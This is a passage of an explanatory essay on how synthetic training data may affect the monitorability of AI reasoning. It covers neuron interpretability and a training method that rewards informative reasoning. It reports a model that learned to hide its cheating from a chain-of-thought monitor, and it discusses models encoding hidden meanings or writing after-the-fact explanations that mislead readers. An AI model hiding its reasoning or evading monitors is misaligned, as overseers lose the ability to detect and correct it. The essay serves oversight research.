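It is less obvious why model-generated data would increase control. One possible reason is that it contains many examples of an assistant following instructions, including examples where the assistant writes out its reasoning. Human writers are seldom told how to think aloud. A model that learned about reasoning mostly from other models' polished solutions might adjust its own reasoning to the reader, as it does with other writing. If so, the content of the synthetic text matters more than its share of the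 corpus, and a developer could add billions of rephrased web pages with little effect on control.

### Neurons, and comparisons that isolate the data

As models' visible reasoning becomes less informative, it matters more whether researchers can understand their internals. One encouraging finding comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons, the individual units of a network, are understandable as they are. Researchers usually think each neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things, so they use sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. For example, a neuron that rises above zero for legal language and falls below it for recipes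 would count as having one job in each direction.

In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If both findings hold widely, researchers could learn much from a network's neurons without first training a second network to split them up. This would help with models that reason without writing out their steps, because the calculation still has to happen somewhere in the activations.

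But a neuron with a single function might respond very consistently to a pattern that nobody has named, like some of the features in the DNA model. Researchers would also need to compare this count with the same count for a network with random weights, since such networks can yield features that look meaningful. Even if researchers understood most neurons individually, they would still be far from understanding how thousands of them solve a problem together. In December, UK AISI judged that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

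These findings also don't show that human text makes neurons understandable. To test that, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in who wrote their training data. Kang and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues trained matched models that come closest to this, but neither group tested whether people could understand them. Researchers could count the understandable neurons in models like these without much extra work. Measuring how readable a model's reasoning is would require larger models, because models with a few billion parameters and no further training rarely reason well enough to be worth monitoring.

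A fair test would compare models with the same architecture and the same reinforcement learning at equal perplexity on the same human text, perhaps by stopping the one with lower perplexity early. Matching only the amount of training would not be enough, because one data mixture may lead to lower perplexity, and its model may write less for that reason alone. If people still found one model's reasoning harder to follow, or its neurons harder to name, the authorship of the data would be the most likely explanation.

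### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers may be able to repair some of the loss, whatever caused it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning that is informative about what the model does next. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

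The model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for a piece of reasoning z with output o is

r = (1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log (average over k of π(o | x, zₖ))]

where x is the prompt, |o| is the number of tokens in the output, π is the probability the model gives to the output, and z₁, z₂ and so on are all the pieces of reasoning for that prompt. Suppose there are four, and one of them leads the model to answer "B". With that reasoning the model gives "B" a probability of 80%, and with each of the other three it gives "B" 20%. The average is 35%, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If all four consisted of the same stock phrases and each gave "B" a probability of 35%, the reward would be zero. The method therefore works against one of the dangers of synthetic text, reasoning that reads well but could precede any answer.

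A model could also earn this reward by inventing a code that links meaningless reasoning to particular outputs. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. They also give the same reward to everything in the most informative quarter, so that training concentrates on the rest.

They tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write less and then tried to recover what its reasoning had lost. An AI judge scored the reasoning on Emmons and colleagues' two measures, and the table combines them into one score out of 4:

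| Test | Original score | After shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the shortening kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The training used science questions, and the recovery was weakest on mathematics, where a reader probably most needs the missing steps. The original losses were also small, so these results provide little evidence about a model whose reasoning had become very hard to read.

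In another experiment, a small Qwen model had been trained against a monitor and had learned to leave its cheating out of its reasoning, so the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, and it wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest cases, up from 2.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so the improvement came from the content of the reasoning rather than its length.

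The third experiment is the most relevant to synthetic data. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a summary for a wider audience, that monitorability also improved in a model that had become harder to monitor after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. In this kind of fine-tuning, a model is trained on generated documents that describe something and changes its behaviour to fit, without seeing examples of the behaviour. The damage therefore seems to come from what the documents describe, and human-written documents with the same content would presumably have a similar effect. The experiment is evidence that a developer can undo one harmful effect of synthetic text, but it doesn't test whether the method would help a model that had learned most of its language from other models.

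A more basic limit is that the reward measures how informative the reasoning is to the model itself. Gemma treated the word "lack" as a request for brevity, and reasoning full of such words could earn a high reward while misleading a person. The penalty discourages new private meanings but preserves any the model already has. Reasoning that stated the answer without explaining it could also score well, although the judge's completeness scores suggest this was not the main effect in the shortened model.

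The training also doesn't make a model rely on what it writes for problems it can already solve without written steps. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning had more influence on the final answer after training, which is a good sign, but their models still needed written steps for much of what they did. A model with Astra's abilities could learn to write a full explanation of a half-hour problem that it had solved before writing the first word, and a reader would need some other way to check that the explanation was true.
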